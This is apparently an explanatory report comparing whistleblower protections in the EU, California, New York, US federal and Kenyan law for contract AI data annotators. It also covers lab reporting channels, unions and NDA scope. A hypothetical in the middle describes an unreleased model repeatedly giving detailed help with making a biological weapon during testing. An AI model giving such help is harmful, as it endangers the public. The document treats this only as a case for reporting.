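| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | It has no whistleblower rules of its own | – | – |
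| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security flaws that could let someone steal the technology | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or managers |

The EU directive is by far the broadest of these. A worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, so an honest mistake doesn't remove their protection. The directive also overrides confidentiality agreements where the worker reasonably thinks the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. The retaliation it forbids includes the two forms that contractors most need to fear, being blacklisted across an industry and having a contract for services ended early.

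It also shifts the burden of proof. Once a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had another reason. In a case like Sama's, the order of events proves little by itself, but under this rule it could be enough to make the company explain its decision. Only workers who had made a report could use the presumption, so it would not help the hundreds of colleagues who lost their jobs at the same time.

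Going straight to a newspaper is riskier. The directive protects public disclosure if the worker has reported to an authority and got no adequate response, normally within three months. Otherwise, they need reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the problem, or that reporting to one would expose them to retaliation. Data protection was already within the directive's scope in February 2026, so the glasses workers might have had an argument under it, but they would have had to explain why they went to the press.

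California's law is narrow in three ways. It binds only developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. It covers only dangers from catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. And it protects only employees with particular safety duties, which excludes contractors and many of a developer's own engineers. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have explicitly covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on managing critical risks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

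A vendor's employee in California can still use the state's general whistleblower law. It protects employees who report suspected illegal activity to the government or to someone at work who can investigate it. It doesn't protect employees who report a danger they don't suspect is illegal, or who go to the press.

Workers in New York also have to rely on general labour law, which is surprisingly good for freelancers. The state's whistleblower statute counts independent contractors as employees if they carry out the business's work and don't employ anyone themselves. It covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, as well as breaches of the law. A freelancer who evaluates models in New York may therefore have better protection than one in California, even though California has whistleblower rules written specifically for AI.

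Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced the federal bill in 2025. It would cover independent contractors nationwide and stop companies from making workers sign away their rights. A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department took too long.

### An annotator in Nairobi

Suppose a vendor that works for a Californian lab employs an annotator in Nairobi. While testing an unreleased model, she repeatedly gets it to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. She reports this to her team lead, who tells her to keep labelling. She then writes to a contact at the lab, and the vendor takes her off the project and later dismisses her.

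*Under the EU directive*, she has the best case on paper. The AI Act applies to labs outside the EU that offer their models there, and it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. If she has reasonable grounds to think the lab is failing to do this, she can report a breach. The directive covers people who work for suppliers, as she does, and its text doesn't require her to be an EU citizen or resident. The EU's AI Office also takes anonymous reports through an online tool.

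But she would probably struggle to get her job back this way, because member states carry out the directive through their own laws and courts, and a Kenyan employer dismissed a Kenyan worker in Kenya. A European court could help her much more easily if the vendor or the lab had made the decision at an office in Dublin. She could safely give European regulators useful information if they kept her name secret, but she couldn't count on the directive to protect her if the vendor worked out who she was.

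*SB 53* almost certainly doesn't protect her. She isn't the lab's employee, and a court might doubt that her job was to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. California's courts also presume that the state's laws don't apply to events outside California. The act does require the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. She could try that, but she would have no protection for doing so, and a dangerous answer in a test may not count as an incident if it has harmed nobody.

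The RAISE Act does not protect a worker in Kenya who has a Kenyan employer and no connection with New York, and the state's general law is unlikely to protect her either.

*The federal bill* covers concerns like hers, that a lab is ignoring a substantial danger to public safety. But American courts presume that federal laws don't apply abroad unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In 2006 an appeals court applied that presumption to Ruben Carnero, an Argentine who had reported suspected accounting fraud while working for Latin American subsidiaries of Boston Scientific. It held that the whistleblower rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounts, didn't protect him. Congress could avoid the same result by stating in the AI bill that it covers workers abroad who supply American labs.

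That leaves Kenya's Employment Act, which requires an employer to prove that it had a valid reason for a dismissal. Under the Act, a worker's complaint against the employer isn't a valid reason, but the vendor might argue that this rule doesn't cover Grace's warning because it is about the client's model. If she won, a court could order the vendor to reinstate her or pay her up to 12 months' gross salary, which would be roughly $2,760 at about $230 a month. That amount is unlikely to worry a lab or even most vendors.

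She may be able to sue the lab in Kenya as well. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, in a case brought by the former moderator Daniel Motaung. The ruling did not decide whether Meta owed workers anything, and the case was still going on in April 2026, according to The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator*.

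She would be worse off in all of these systems if she had noticed a more ordinary fault, such as guidelines that reward answers giving users in Kenya an American suicide hotline number. That fault could hurt someone, but it probably breaks no specific law and falls far short of a catastrophe. An annotator who reports it has to rely on the goodwill of the vendor and the lab.

### Are labs' reporting channels open to contractors?

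SB 53 requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The developer must update whoever made the report every month on its investigation and regularly pass reports to its officers and directors. The duty covers only people who meet the act's narrow definition of an employee, so a lab can comply without letting any annotators use the channel. The EU directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have a channel for their own staff, and allows but does not require them to open it to contractors and suppliers' workers.

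Labs' public promises also mostly concern staff. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous process for reporting failures to follow the policy. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, a few months after the press revealed that its exit agreements had let it threaten the shares of former employees who criticised the company. Even the employees who campaigned for change that year, in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked for an anonymous process for "current and former employees" and didn't mention contractors.

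Labs tend to rely on vendors to protect the vendors' workers when they raise concerns. Google's supplier code of conduct, for example, expects suppliers to let workers raise concerns without fear of retaliation. This arrangement is reasonable for a complaint about a supervisor but much less useful for a concern about the client's model. Some annotators can write directly to a lab's researchers with ordinary questions, but no lab appears to have publicly promised annotators that they can report a danger anonymously and keep their work.

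A lab could open its existing reporting channel to vendors' workers fairly cheaply by putting the address in every set of guidelines, accepting reports without a name or employee number, and contractually forbidding vendors from trying to identify the sender. If an outside company ran the channel and forwarded reports, annotators could use it without knowing which lab was behind a code name. The lab would probably receive many complaints about pay and faulty tasks, and someone would have to sort them.

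### What unions and worker associations have obtained

Unlike a hotline, a group can protect individuals by publishing a complaint without revealing which member made it. The Alphabet Workers Union-CWA accepts vendors' staff and contractors as well as Google's own employees. Most of Google's workforce hasn't voted for the union, so Google doesn't have to bargain with it as the representative of the whole workforce. The union has therefore relied mainly on publicity and legal complaints.

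In early 2023, after a union campaign, raters at a subsidiary of Appen got a raise to at least $14 an hour. That May one of them, Ed Stackhouse, wrote to Congress that the speed at which raters had to work could make Google's chatbot dangerous. Appen dismissed him and five others in June, citing business conditions. The union filed a complaint with the federal labour board, and the six reportedly got their jobs back. A freelancer in the same position couldn't have made that complaint, because American labour law protects collective action by employees but not by independent contractors.

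Formal recognition hasn't always helped. In April 2023 a group of contractors who worked on YouTube Music through the outsourcing firm Cognizant voted unanimously to join the union. The labour board ruled that Google was their joint employer and had to bargain with them, but Google refused and challenged the decision in court. The workers lost their jobs when their contract ended in February 2024, while the dispute was unresolved.

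AWU-CWA and TechEquity want AI companies and their contractors to let data workers organise and bargain without fear of breaching an NDA. At a minimum, this would let annotators compare instructions and working conditions with each other.

Kenya's worker groups have so far won information and publicity more than contracts. The African Content Moderators Union worked with the Swiss nonprofit Personaldata.io to map how data work from 39 African countries passes through subcontractors to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Besides its political use, the map can help workers send a warning to the right company by showing them who the client is. More than 150 organisations signed a letter supporting the Kenyan investigation of the glasses.

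The Data Labelers Association represents annotators in Kenya and speaks publicly for them. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told Arends that if she worked directly for Meta, she would have good pay and protection against the harms of the work. The association appears to have no collective agreement with any lab or vendor, and it couldn't prevent the redundancies at Sama. It may still make speaking up safer, since a journalist or regulator can contact the association instead of looking for an individual worker.

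### What confidentiality should and shouldn't cover

Labs' reasons for keeping attack prompts, rubrics and test questions secret still hold when a worker wants to report a concern. Annotators also see only fragments of a project and can easily misread them, for example by mistaking a deliberately dangerous test model for a product that is about to launch. In the glasses case, confidentiality also protected the people in the recordings, and a worker who had copied a video as evidence would have violated their privacy again.

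The workers could describe the kind of footage they were reviewing without showing it, though. Their descriptions embarrassed Meta but identified nobody and would have been of almost no use to a competitor. Similarly, an annotator can say that a model helps with biological weapons without repeating what it wrote. The labs' arguments for confidentiality are strong for raw data, prompts and technical methods, but much weaker for the existence of a hazard.

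The arguments for confidentiality are weaker still when the recipient is an authority that can keep a secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person isn't liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other breach of the law. Companies must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, including those with contractors and consultants, or in a policy the agreements refer to. The act doesn't protect people from losing their work, and it covers only reports to American officials, not to Kenya's data protection office, for example. US labour law also generally bars companies from forbidding non-management employees to discuss their pay and conditions with each other.

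An NDA could state in a few plain sentences that annotators may report a suspected danger or breach of the law to the lab, a regulator in any country or a lawyer, and that they may describe their working conditions to anyone. It could also include a request to leave out personal data and working attack instructions unless the recipient needs them. The lab would have to agree to this wording, because its contract with the vendor normally requires the vendor to bind its workers to the same secrecy.
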